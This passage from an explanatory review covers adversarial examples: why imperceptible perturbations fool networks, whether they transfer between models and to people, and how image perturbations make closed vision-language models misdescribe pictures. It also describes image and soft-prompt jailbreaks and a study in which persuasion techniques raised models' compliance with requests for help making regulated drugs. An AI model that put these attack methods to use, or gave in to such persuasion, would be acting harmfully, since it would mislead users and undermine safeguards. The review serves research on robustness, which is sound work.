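Mądry and his co-authors ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points around individual pictures. The final losses were nearly the same every time, but the perturbations were far apart, so a picture has many different perturbations that are about equally harmful. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

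*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how little change such an attack needs. The paper's network was right 94.1% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 photographs in ten categories. After 100-step attacks, it was right 66.5% of the time when pixel values could change by at most 1/255, and 3.7% of the time when the limit was 3/255. The last two figures are upper limits, since a stronger attack might succeed where this one failed.

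### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and his co-authors thought the linear example explained real networks too. Engineers build networks from nearly linear components because such networks are easier to train, and small changes to the input then add up much as they do in the table. Their best evidence was that an attack derived by treating the network as linear works on many kinds of network. Earlier researchers had blamed extreme non-linearity, which could not explain why plain linear classifiers also fail.

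Later tests count against a strict version of this idea. Many networks consist of a very large number of linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, and that the path between them has significantly more bends than a path in a random direction. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that the linear account is hard to reconcile with the fact that attacks using many steps work better than attacks using one. If a network were truly linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere, so recalculating it at each step would not help.

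A looser version of the linear explanation still holds, because a function with many bends can keep the same general slope. The arithmetic explains how changes too small to see can have a large combined effect, but not why training makes a network sensitive to patterns people don't notice.

### Patterns that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that an imperceptible change can alter a model's answer because it alters faint patterns that help to predict the label. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use a faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of cats as readily as it uses ears.

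They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the most harmful change allowed:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. It works on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse it with a change people can't see.

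To show that such features exist, Ilyas and his co-authors trained a classifier on pictures that all looked mislabelled. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, chose a random label such as "cat", and perturbed the photograph until an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", though it still looked like a dog to a person. They did this to the whole CIFAR-10 training set, trained a new classifier on the result, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

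The new classifier scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained normally. If the perturbations had been meaningless, it would have learned nothing about cats and scored about 10%, the rate for guessing among ten categories. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the corresponding scores were 87.9% and 96.6%.

A second version of the experiment makes it less plausible that the perturbations added a little of what people do see in cats. Ilyas and his co-authors gave every picture of a given category the same wrong label, so that all the dogs, for instance, were labelled cats. A classifier that learned from the visible animals would call real dogs cats and score close to zero, but the new classifier scored 43.7%. Crawford and her co-authors repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4% respectively.

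Ilyas and his co-authors also tried the reverse, rebuilding the training pictures to contain mainly robust features. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier with some resistance to attack. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the classifier was right 42.2% of the time against perturbations of size 3/255 but only 2.0% of the time at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network was right 61.6% of the time. So removing non-robust features from the data is harder than it first appeared. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful at all.

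Some attacks don't use real patterns in the data. Crawford and her co-authors attacked one network and checked whether the perturbation also shifted the average answer of four copies, trained in the same way from different random starting points. They reasoned that a real pattern in the data should affect all the networks, while a quirk of one network should not. At a perturbation size of 1/255, 64% of the successful attacks barely affected the copies. The share fell to 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. When they designed perturbations to fool only one network, training on the mislabelled pictures gave accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. Small random shifts, rotations and colour changes restored the original label for 86% of these pictures.

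So Ilyas and his co-authors appear to be right about most perturbations of the size researchers usually study, and quirks of individual networks explain many of the smallest ones. But the four copies in the test shared an architecture and a training method, so they could also share a quirk that has nothing to do with cats.

### What happens inside the network

Two papers from 2025 describe how small changes to an input could add up inside a network. Networks represent concepts as directions in a space of numbers, usually with more concepts than dimensions. ResNet-18, for example, calculates scores for 1,000 ImageNet categories from 512 numbers. The directions therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition, so activating one concept slightly activates others.

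An ordinary picture activates only a few concepts, so the overlap has little effect. An attacker can activate many at once. Suppose "gibbon" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 unrelated concepts, and the attacker raises the activation of each by 0.2. The total effect on "gibbon" is 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, as much as if the picture had contained a gibbon.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the overlaps between features in small artificial networks to calculate the best attack. Projected gradient descent found attacks that closely matched the calculated one, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers conclude that overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not required.

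Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition, the overlap of features inside a network, could be the main cause. In their small networks, more overlap generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. They also suggest that the new classifier learned from the mislabelled pictures because the perturbations contained overlapping mixtures of useful features. They did not test this, but it is another possible explanation for the result.

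Salvatore and his co-authors estimated how many independent directions there are among the pictures that a network confidently calls "cat". They found about 20 for real photographs of one category, but more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for the pictures that a standard ImageNet network accepts. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction in the space of possible pictures, any photograph is likely to be close to it.

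Among 18 networks, those with smaller regions were harder to attack, as this account predicts. This is a correlation, and Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine how close a picture is to the region. But even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks they tested had regions of about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs by the same measure.

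### Is the classifier fooled?

If a perturbation contains a pattern that really does predict "gibbon", it is less clear that the classifier has made a mistake. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that researchers too often assume a pattern must be either signal or noise, and he adds a third possibility, the artefact. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, is useful for predicting where the light came from, but there was no flare in the scene.

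Non-robust features might be artefacts of this kind, or they might be real properties that people can't perceive, like the colour contrasts some birds see in plumage that looks plain to us. Buckner leaves the question open and suggests checking whether different methods find the same feature. Some evidence suggests they do, since Ilyas and his co-authors found that several architectures could learn from the mislabelled pictures.

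The sense in which a perturbation "fools" a network depends on what it exploits. If it exploits a quirk of that one network, the network has malfunctioned without being misled by anything like evidence. If it exploits a real pattern, the attacker has forged evidence by adding to a picture of a panda something that normally appears in pictures of gibbons. This is closer to the imitation grasp in a French drop. The features account therefore makes adversarial examples more like magic tricks than they first appear, although people can't see the forged evidence.

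Buckner also notes that there is usually no fact about what an artificially generated image "really" depicts. This is convincing for an image a computer made from scratch, but the panda picture began as a photograph of a panda. Anyone using a classifier to find out what was in front of the camera has received a wrong answer, even if there are good statistical reasons for it. In that sense, "fooled" is still the right word.

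### Attacks that people can see but not understand

The same mathematics can also produce inputs that people easily notice. Salvatore and his co-authors started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned a category more than 90% confidence. With standard networks, the resulting pictures still looked like noise. A person can see that such a picture is odd but can't tell what effect it will have on the network.

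Buckner describes a 2019 study by Zhou and Firestone in which people looked at nonsense images and guessed which label a computer had given each one. They did better than chance on most of the images.

Optimisation attacks on text usually produce something unintelligible. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter, but can only change a token such as "dog" by replacing it with a different one, which a reader can see. The attacker can still use the gradient to find replacements that might make the wanted output more likely, try some of them, keep what works and repeat. Unless the search is also set up to favour readable text, the result is often a string of unrelated fragments. A person checking the text could delete them without knowing what they were for.

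Salvatore and colleagues think there are probably exponentially many gibberish sequences that make a language model produce any given next token. They measured the equivalent for images but not for text. However, they cite a 2024 study that used such sequences to attack language models.

Searching among tokens is harder than adjusting pixels, so for a time text attacks were less effective than image attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) recounts early experiments in which text attacks often failed against chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. The experimenters attributed these failures to the search methods rather than the training. Small changes to images could still control models that accepted both images and text.

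### Current models

Ordinary image classifiers remain easy to attack. Salvatore and his co-authors cite a standard ImageNet network whose accuracy is 76.5% on clean photographs and 0% under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that 30 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers did better, but averaged only 46.7% accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255. The best of 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers reached 75.3% at 8/255. All of these classifiers date from 2024 or earlier.

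Much recent work concerns vision-language models, which take pictures or video along with text and answer in words. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, tried to make such a model describe a different picture from the one it received. Their main target was Qwen3-VL, whose parameters are public. The model converts each region of a picture into internal tokens, which its language part then processes. The attack adjusts the pixels until the tokens for each region resemble those a second picture would produce in the same place.

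They tested 469 pairs of pictures and asked the model separate questions about each altered picture. They counted a replacement as complete only if the model named the main object of the second picture, confirmed that it was present, and denied that the original object was present.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Model confirms the new object | Complete replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
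| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

An older kind of attack, which optimises the model's reply to one question, stayed at around 24% even at 16/255. It often got the model to name the new object, but did much worse when the question changed or when the model had to deny that the original object was there.

On video, the new attack achieved complete replacement in 35.9% of cases with a perturbation of only 1/255. Results on still images were similar for the older Qwen2.5-VL.

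Sometimes the model's answer combined the two pictures. In one case, the original showed a dog on sunlit stone steps, the second picture showed a tabby cat, and the model described a tabby cat lying on sunlit stone steps. Zhang and colleagues observe that a coherent answer like this gives a human checker little sign that anything is wrong.

Their experiments measure the models' sensitivity under conditions that favor the attacker. The perturbations did not have to survive compression or resizing, and the video attack altered only the frames the model would sample, so a different sampling rate would select unaltered ones. The attack also requires the model's parameters, though perhaps not all of them. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that calculates gradients only for the vision encoder, the part that processes the picture, and concludes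 that current models are still vulnerable. When a company keeps its model's parameters private, attackers cannot calculate even those gradients, so they usually have to build the perturbation on another model and hope it also works on the target.

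## Does a perturbation made for one model fool other models, or people?

Contrary to a common belief, some adversarial perturbations fool models other than the one the attacker used to build them. Researchers have known this since 2013, and in 2026 perturbations built on freely available models could change how leading closed models, whose parameters are private, described a picture. How often a perturbation transfers to other models depends largely on its size and on what the attacker wants the model to do. The very smallest ones tend to work only on the model used to build them, as Crawford and her co-authors found.

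### From one classifier to another

Elsayed and colleagues recount that the perturbations Szegedy and his co-authors made often fooled networks with a different design and networks trained on different data. Later researchers found that perturbations made for a neural network could even fool other kinds of program, such as decision trees. Some perturbations still worked in a photograph of the altered picture. An attacker could also improve the odds by designing one perturbation to fool several models, because a perturbation that fools five networks is more likely to fool a sixth.

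Elsayed and his co-authors built perturbations to fool ten networks, then tried the pictures on two more, one of them adversarially trained. The attacks succeeded 57 to 89% of the time, depending on the pictures. When they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, the two networks changed their answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, so the networks were responding to the pattern rather than the amount of noise. However, people could notice these perturbations, which moved pixel values by 32 or 40 steps out of 255.

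Ilyas and his co-authors argue that perturbations contain patterns that really do predict a category. If so, any network that has learned those patterns will respond to them, which would explain why a perturbation made for one model can fool others.

### Pictures that jailbroke one model and no other

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 vision-language models and found almost no transfer of optimised images between them, although there had been good reason to expect it.

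Each of the vision-language models has a connector, a small network that translates the vision encoder's output into a form the language model can use. To make a picture that would act as a jailbreak, the researchers collected harmful requests together with answers that were both harmful and useful, then adjusted a picture until a model that received it was likely to give such answers. The picture did not have to look like anything in particular, so they had far more freedom than an attacker who must hide a perturbation in a photograph. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the replies were.

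Every picture jailbroke the model it was optimised against, after fewer than 500 steps. The pictures had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same encoder or language model. Optimising one picture against eight models took about as many steps as optimising it against one. That picture jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

The team then looked for transfer where it should be easiest, between nearly identical models. The score was about 87.5% on the model they attacked. On models that had started from the same parameters but trained on extra data, the same picture raised the score from about 15% to between 40 and 60%. They also tried a picture on a later version of the attacked model that had gone through its training data three times instead of once, and the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack. The attack failed completely on a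 model that had the same parts but whose connector was first trained in a separate stage. Attacking eight models nearly identical to a target together produced strong transfer, except to the model with the separately trained connector.

The exception suggests that the connector matters a great deal. Schaeffer and colleagues also offer an explanation based on counting. The number of possible 20-token attack strings from a vocabulary of 160,000 has 105 digits, while the number of possible 512 by 512 colour pictures has about 1.9 million. With so many pictures to choose from, an optimiser may be able to find one that fools each of eight models separately, without exploiting anything they have in common. This would explain why attacking more models didn't help, but not why the same tactic does help against image classifiers, which also have an enormous number of possible inputs.

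Schaeffer and his co-authors say they tried hard to find transferable attacks on these models and mostly failed, but they do not claim that none exist.

### Two networks that always agree

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose a way to reconcile these results. They argue that data-space attacks, which change the input that all models share, can transfer between models, but that representation-space attacks, which change one model's internal encoding of the input, transfer only if the two models' encodings are aligned.

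Suppose a network turns a picture into two numbers, 3 and 2, and its score for "panda" is the first number. A second network rotates the same pair of numbers by 90 degrees, storing them as −2 and 3, and its score for "panda" is the second number. Both networks give this picture a score of 3, and they agree on every other picture too.

If an attacker with access to the original network's internals subtracts 1 from its first number, the network's score drops to 2. The same subtraction in the rotated network changes −2 to −3 and leaves the score at 3. But if the attacker alters the picture so that the original network computes 2 and 2, the rotated network computes −2 and 2, and both scores drop to 2.

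The general proof works the same way. Let φ(x) be the list of H numbers that a network computes from an input x, and let w be the weights that turn the list into an output:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

The rotated network uses φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw, where Q is a rotation. The rotation cancels out, so that

w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x).

This holds for every input, including x + δ, so a data-space attack does exactly the same harm to both networks.

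A representation-space attack adds δ to the internal list instead. It changes the original network's output by w · δ and the rotated network's output by w̃ · δ, which equals w · (Qδ). For a given size of δ, the strongest attack on the original network points in the same direction as w. The share of its force that carries over is then

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so R is close to zero. If Q is a random rotation, R is as likely to be negative as positive, which means that half the time the attack pushes the second network the wrong way. Ignoring the sign, the average is

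E|R| ≈ √(2 / (πH)).

With H = 4,096, a typical size for a language model, the attack keeps about 1.2% of its force on average. Gupta and colleagues also show that the chance of keeping at least a share t is no more than 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2), so the chance of keeping at least 10% is less than 3 in a billion.

The average harm is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions, so halving it takes four times as many dimensions. Only the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially, although the paper states in one heading that the harm does.

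### How much does the proof establish?

The data-space half of the proof is true almost by definition, because two networks that compute the same function give the same output for every input, adversarial or not. Real networks agree on most ordinary pictures but may disagree on the strange ones that attackers look for, so the proof doesn't show how often a real data-space attack will transfer.

The other half depends on the rotation being random. Gupta and her co-authors acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a rotation. They may also differ by less, since networks trained on similar data could have partly matching encodings. The researchers cite a hypothesis that the internal representations of large models are converging, which they think could eventually allow one representation-space attack to work on many models. For that to happen, the models would have to share coordinates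 as well as structure, because the attack in the proof fails even though the two networks have identical structure.

The team trained ten copies of the image classifier ResNet-18 that differed only in their random starting points, then made perturbations to get 20 pictures of one category classified as another. Perturbations added to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on new copies as on the attacked ones. Perturbations added to the numbers inside the network worked on the attacked copies but rarely on others. Of these, the ones added at the earliest layer tested transferred best, perhaps because the copies had not yet diverged much at that point.

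For language models, the attack was a soft prompt, a sequence of 80 artificial token encodings that no user could type. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model mostly had no effect on independently developed models whose encodings had the same number of dimensions. But among 13 versions of one Llama model, all further trained from the same starting point, many soft prompts worked as well on the other versions as on the one they were made for.

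The researchers used cosine similarity to compare the models' encodings of the same texts. This measure is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was above 0.9 for the related versions and below 0.05 for independent models. On another measure, which ignores rotations, some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99. Such pairs have similar structure in different coordinates, much like the imaginary case in the proof, and they are probably the best evidence that the proof describes something real. However, the soft prompts were unreliable even against the models they were made for, and Gupta and colleagues say this limits their conclusions.

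Researchers optimised strings of text against two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0 to 100%, and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model. The test included no pictures, so it only tested text attacks on language models with a vision component. These strings differ from persuasive messages, which may transfer from one agent to another because of what they mean.

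In another experiment, more relevant to pictures, the team bypassed the encoder and connector and optimised the numbers that the language model receives from them. These attacks did transfer, which again suggests that the connector stops image jailbreaks from transferring.

Gupta and her co-authors conclude that for these models text is the data, while pictures behave like changes to the representation. This stretches their own distinction, which would class a change to pixels as a data-space attack because pixels are an input that all the models share. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that separately trained connectors encode pictures in unrelated coordinates, so noise tuned to one connector does not work on another. Yet every competent model recognises a dog in an ordinary photograph, so a perturbation might transfer if it contained something that any encoder would recognise.

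### Attacks on closed models

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that a perturbation made for some models can fool others. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, tried to make closed models describe a target picture chosen by the attacker instead of the one they received. They adjusted the original picture until three public vision encoders gave it an encoding similar to the target's, without optimising any model's reply. At each step they used a random crop, so that different parts of the altered picture had to carry details of the target.

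Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) extended the approach in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They used five public models, matched groups of local details as well as the whole picture, and varied the brightness and colour balance during optimisation so that the attack would depend less on any one encoder. In August 2026 they tested 1,000 pairs of pictures on several recent models.

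In both studies, the closed model described the altered picture and the target picture, and a judge model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The studies required different scores for success.

| Attack | Largest change | Score required | OpenAI model | Google model | Anthropic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 4/255 | above 0.3 | GPT-4o: 26% | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 11% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 1% |
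| Li and colleagues | 8/255 | above 0.3 | GPT-4o: 82% | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 46% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 5% |
| Li and colleagues | 16/255 | above 0.3 | GPT-4o: 95% | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 78% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 29% |
| Jia and colleagues | 16/255 | at least 0.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81% | Claude Opus 5: 76% |

Other attacks give similar results. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 69% on Claude 4.6 and 77% on Claude 4.7. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) covered parts of each picture, recorded how an open model's descriptions changed, and concentrated the perturbation on the areas that affected the descriptions most. They built the perturbation without querying the closed models they were targeting, which were GPT-5,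 Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their highest success rate was 93%.

The newest models in these studies are somewhat harder to fool, but the attacks still often work. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 60 to 61% against GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, its hardest targets.

Newer models are not always safer. Jia and colleagues reran the attack of Li and colleagues under their own stricter rule, and it succeeded 22% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 54% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's models seem to have become more resistant to this attack and Anthropic's less resistant, though some of the rise for Claude could be because the rerun used five public models instead of three.

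The attacks usually get a model to report the wrong subject, but they rarely replace the whole scene. A score of 0.5 means roughly that the two descriptions have the same main subject but differ in perspective or detail. The judge is also told not to penalize extra information that doesn't contradict the other description, so a reply that mentions both the target and the original might pass. With a required score of 0.9, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, succeeded only 3 to 15% of the time on closed models. Li and colleagues instead compared descriptions with keywords that people had chosen for each target picture. GPT-4o's description matched at least a quarter of the keywords for 82% of the altered pictures, but matched all of them for only 13%.

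Making a model misdescribe a picture is also different from jailbreaking the model. Schaeffer and his co-authors wanted one picture that would make a model answer almost any harmful request, and they optimised it through the model's replies. The newer attacks have an easier goal and use a different method, so their success doesn't show that jailbreak images made with the newer method would transfer. But perturbed pictures can fool a model with an unfamiliar encoder and connector, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pictures always behave like representation-space attacks.

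### Does the perturbation contain the target picture?

Li and colleagues think their perturbations transfer because they carry recognisable details. In earlier attacks that failed, the changes were spread almost evenly over the picture and had no clear content. Closed models sometimes detected something odd and described the picture as "blurry" or "abstract". Depending on the attack, such vague replies made up 6 to 21% of failures on GPT-4o and 45 to 76% on Gemini 2.0.

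Other researchers describe similar content. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as a strength that its perturbations "better capture the characteristics of the target images". *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats such content as a weakness in rival methods. In one of its examples, two of those methods left the outlines of fruit from the target picture on a green leaf, and in another, word-shaped marks are visible in the sky. Mei and her co-authors had a reason to choose unflattering examples, since their own method needs smaller changes. But their method also needs access to the target's vision encoder, which an attacker on a closed model doesn't have.

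It is doubtful whether these perturbations count as imperceptible. A change of 16/255 is about 6% of the brightness range, six times the limit in Wichmann and Geirhos's crocodile conjecture. In three examples measured by Jia and colleagues, the typical change was about 7/255, and the images scored 0.77 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical.

Success drops quickly as the changes become less visible. At a limit of 4/255, the 2025 attack worked on about a quarter of pictures with GPT-4o and almost none with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhao and colleagues report that every transfer attack they tested was weak on the two GPT-6 models at the same limit. So far, an attacker who cannot inspect a leading model has had to choose between a perturbation that is hard to see and one that usually works.

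This makes the successful perturbations more like a French drop, which works on strangers because it imitates an action they all recognise. The resemblance would be stronger if people could recognise what a perturbation contains without already knowing its target.

### Can people guess what the machine saw?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this with older images that had fooled a network. They asked people to "think like a machine" and work out which label the network had given each one.

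In one experiment, 200 people saw 48 artificial patterns that an image classifier had mistaken for familiar objects. It had labelled a round golden blob a "bagel", for example. For each pattern, people chose between the classifier's label and a random label from another pattern. They chose the classifier's label 74% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. This is about what we would expect if they had recognised half of the patterns and guessed on the rest. They chose the classifier's label more often than the random one for 45 of the 48 patterns.

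Colour alone might explain some of this, since a golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. So Zhou and Firestone changed the alternative to the machine's second-ranked label, which for the blob was "pretzel". People still tended to prefer the machine's top label for 71% of the patterns, compared with 94% before. When another group could choose from all 48 labels, the machine's label was among their five most popular answers for 63% of the patterns, against about 10% by chance. Results were similar when the instructions didn't mention a machine and asked what each picture was.

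People did surprisingly well even with pictures that look like television static. When they had to match a label such as "robin" to one of eight such pictures, guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Participants as a group beat that rate for all eight pictures, and 81% of them beat it individually.

The experiment closest to a normal adversarial attack used 100 handwritten digits altered until a network misread them. Participants had to say which incorrect label the network had given each digit, and 89% of them did better than chance. But the changes were easy to see and affected up to 14% of the pixels.

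These results show that even nonsense patterns can contain something that people and networks both respond to. But most of the figures count the people or pictures that beat chance, without measuring by how much. Zhou and Firestone also gave people a list of options, so their results don't show that anyone would have thought of "robin" unprompted.

### Influenced or fooled?

The people who named the wrong digit correctly guessed the machine's mistake, but they did not make it themselves, because they knew what the right digit was. A perturbation influences people if it changes how often they give a certain answer, but it fools them only if they come to believe that the picture shows something it doesn't.

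In their flashed-image experiment, Elsayed and colleagues found evidence that perturbations made for one set of models can fool both other models and people. To make transfer more likely, they put a layer in front of their ten networks that blurred the outer parts of each picture, as the eye does.

In some trials, neither of the two answers was right. People might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the favoured category significantly more than half the time. The perturbation influenced their choices, but they could have made those choices without believing that the aeroplane was a dog.

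In other trials the right answer was available. The pictures came in three groups, and many participants saw more than one group, giving 91 comparisons of a person's accuracy on perturbed and original pictures. Accuracy was lower on the perturbed pictures in 69 of them, when about 45 would be expected if the perturbations had no effect. To check that the perturbations weren't just making the pictures harder to see, the researchers also showed pictures with the perturbation upside down. Accuracy was lower with the perturbation the right way up than upside down in 61 of the 91 comparisons.

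The perturbations fooled some people some of the time, in conditions where they also made many mistakes on ordinary pictures. With unlimited time, people generally saw what the original picture showed. Elsayed and his co-authors argue from this that the perturbations had fooled participants rather than changed what the pictures depicted.

The 2023 study by Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time pressure, and the perturbations then influenced people's choices without making them mistake one object for another. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) gives the example of two copies of a photograph of a vase, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Neither looked anything like a cat, and people asked to pick the more cat-like one typically felt that their choice was arbitrary. Yet people chose the picture perturbed towards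 the category they were asked about more than half the time, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

If the shift were three percentage points, 53 of 100 choices would go in the predicted direction, compared with 50 by chance, so an effect this small shows up only in averages over many answers. The same perturbations made networks misclassify the vase with high confidence, while people still saw a vase. Most viewers have chosen the category the researchers intended only when the changes were much larger, as in the experiments of Gaziv and his colleagues.

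Elsayed and colleagues suggest that human vision may be more robust than the networks they attacked because the brain has many feedback connections that those networks lacked. When an image is flashed briefly, the brain has little time to use them. But they also suggest that people may be vulnerable to perturbations that nobody knows how to make. Researchers can't calculate gradients through a brain, so they built every perturbation in these experiments on an artificial network and then tried it on people. This kind of attack, called a transfer attack, can fail because the target is robust or because it differs too much from the model that the attacker used.

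## Do tricks and social cues that mislead people also mislead AI systems?

Small perturbations designed to mislead neural networks barely mislead people, but deception transfers much better from people to AI systems. Several teams have tested AI systems on material that deceives people, from coin tricks to phishing emails, and each found that some of it misled some systems. However, failure rates vary enormously between systems, and it is much harder to show that the systems fail for the same reasons as people.

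### A network that watched coin tricks

Zaghi-Lara and colleagues filmed a professional magician performing short coin tricks without speech, social cues or special props. They tracked the coins with DeepLabCut, a program biologists use to track moving body parts in video. A person labels the object in a few frames, and the program learns to label the rest. The usual advice is to skip frames where the object is hidden, but in this study the person labelled those too, clicking where she thought the coin was. The program therefore learned her guesses about hidden coins as well as the appearance of visible ones.

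The magician performed five tricks normally. He then deliberately did the throw badly and the grasp slowly so that people could see what happened.

| Trick | People | Network | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw | Fooled | Fooled | The coin is mostly out of sight, and both place it in the closed fist |
| Drop | Fooled | Fooled | Same as the throw |
| Drag | Fooled | Not fooled | There is too much for a person to follow, but the network checks each hand in every frame |
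| Place | Fooled | Not fooled | The coin is in plain view while people attend to something else |
| Grasp | Fooled | Not fooled | People assume that each hand takes one coin, and the network never learned to assume this |
| Throw, done badly | Not fooled | Fooled | The coin flies edge-on, and the network recognises only round coins |
| Grasp, done slowly | Not fooled | Not fooled | It is easy to see what each hand takes |

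The drag and the placed coin failed to fool the network because they depend on human limits. The network processes the whole of each frame at its own pace, so a magician cannot rush or distract it. The throw and the drop did fool it because they depend on a prior about hidden objects that the network shared with people.

The network shared that prior only because a person had supplied it. She clicked on the closed fist and the network learned to mark it, so its "mistake" was a correct copy of her label. The researchers took the training frames from the same videos that the network went on to label, so they couldn't tell whether it had learned anything general about hidden coins. Its learning seems to have been shallow, since it sometimes marked the magician's eyes or jacket buttons when the hand hiding the coin didn't look like the closed fist from training.

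The entries for people are also less reliable than they look, because they record the researchers' own judgement of what would fool a typical viewer, not audience counts. Still, the study shows that a network can encode a human prior, and that some tricks depend on limits a machine doesn't have. A better test of transfer would train a network on many ordinary coin passes, labelled with the coin's true location, and then show it a French drop. If it chose the closed fist, it would have learned the expectation from experience, as spectators do.

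Models that answer questions about video come closer to being misled as people are, because their training data gives them expectations without a cue such as someone pointing at a fist. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) tested such models on cooking videos. When the steps appeared in an unusual order, the models often chose a plausible description that contradicted the video. Most models also gave the standard cooking step when the video was blank, although the correct response was to decline to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 9.3% of the time with a 10-second blank video and 1.0% of the time with a 45-second one. GPT-5-nano answered correctly about 56% of the time.

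This resembles the experiment in which a magician pretended to make a non-existent object vanish and about one viewer in ten named the object. The rates aren't comparable, because the models chose from a list of answers while the viewers wrote their own accounts. In both cases, though, expectation led some to report something they hadn't been shown.

### Persuading a model to break its rules

Language models also receive social cues, mostly as text. The psychologist Robert Cialdini groups common persuasion techniques under seven principles. The review *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* lists several of these principles among the weaknesses that attackers exploit in people.

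Cialdini also co-wrote a large test of these principles on AI, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help with making regulated drugs. All three models reasoned in writing before they answered. For each principle, the researchers wrote one request that used it and a control of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of the three models, six drugs, seven principles and two versions of the request, for a total of 126,000.

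| Principle | What it appeals to | Compliance, control | Compliance, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deference to experts and officials | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | Consistency with earlier behaviour | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise and friendliness | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | Returning a favour | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Limited time or supply | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% |
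| Unity | Shared identity, such as family | 23% | 45% |

Persuasion raised overall compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of three models with seven principles, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. This consistency is more impressive than the average because it makes it unlikely that one odd model produced the result.

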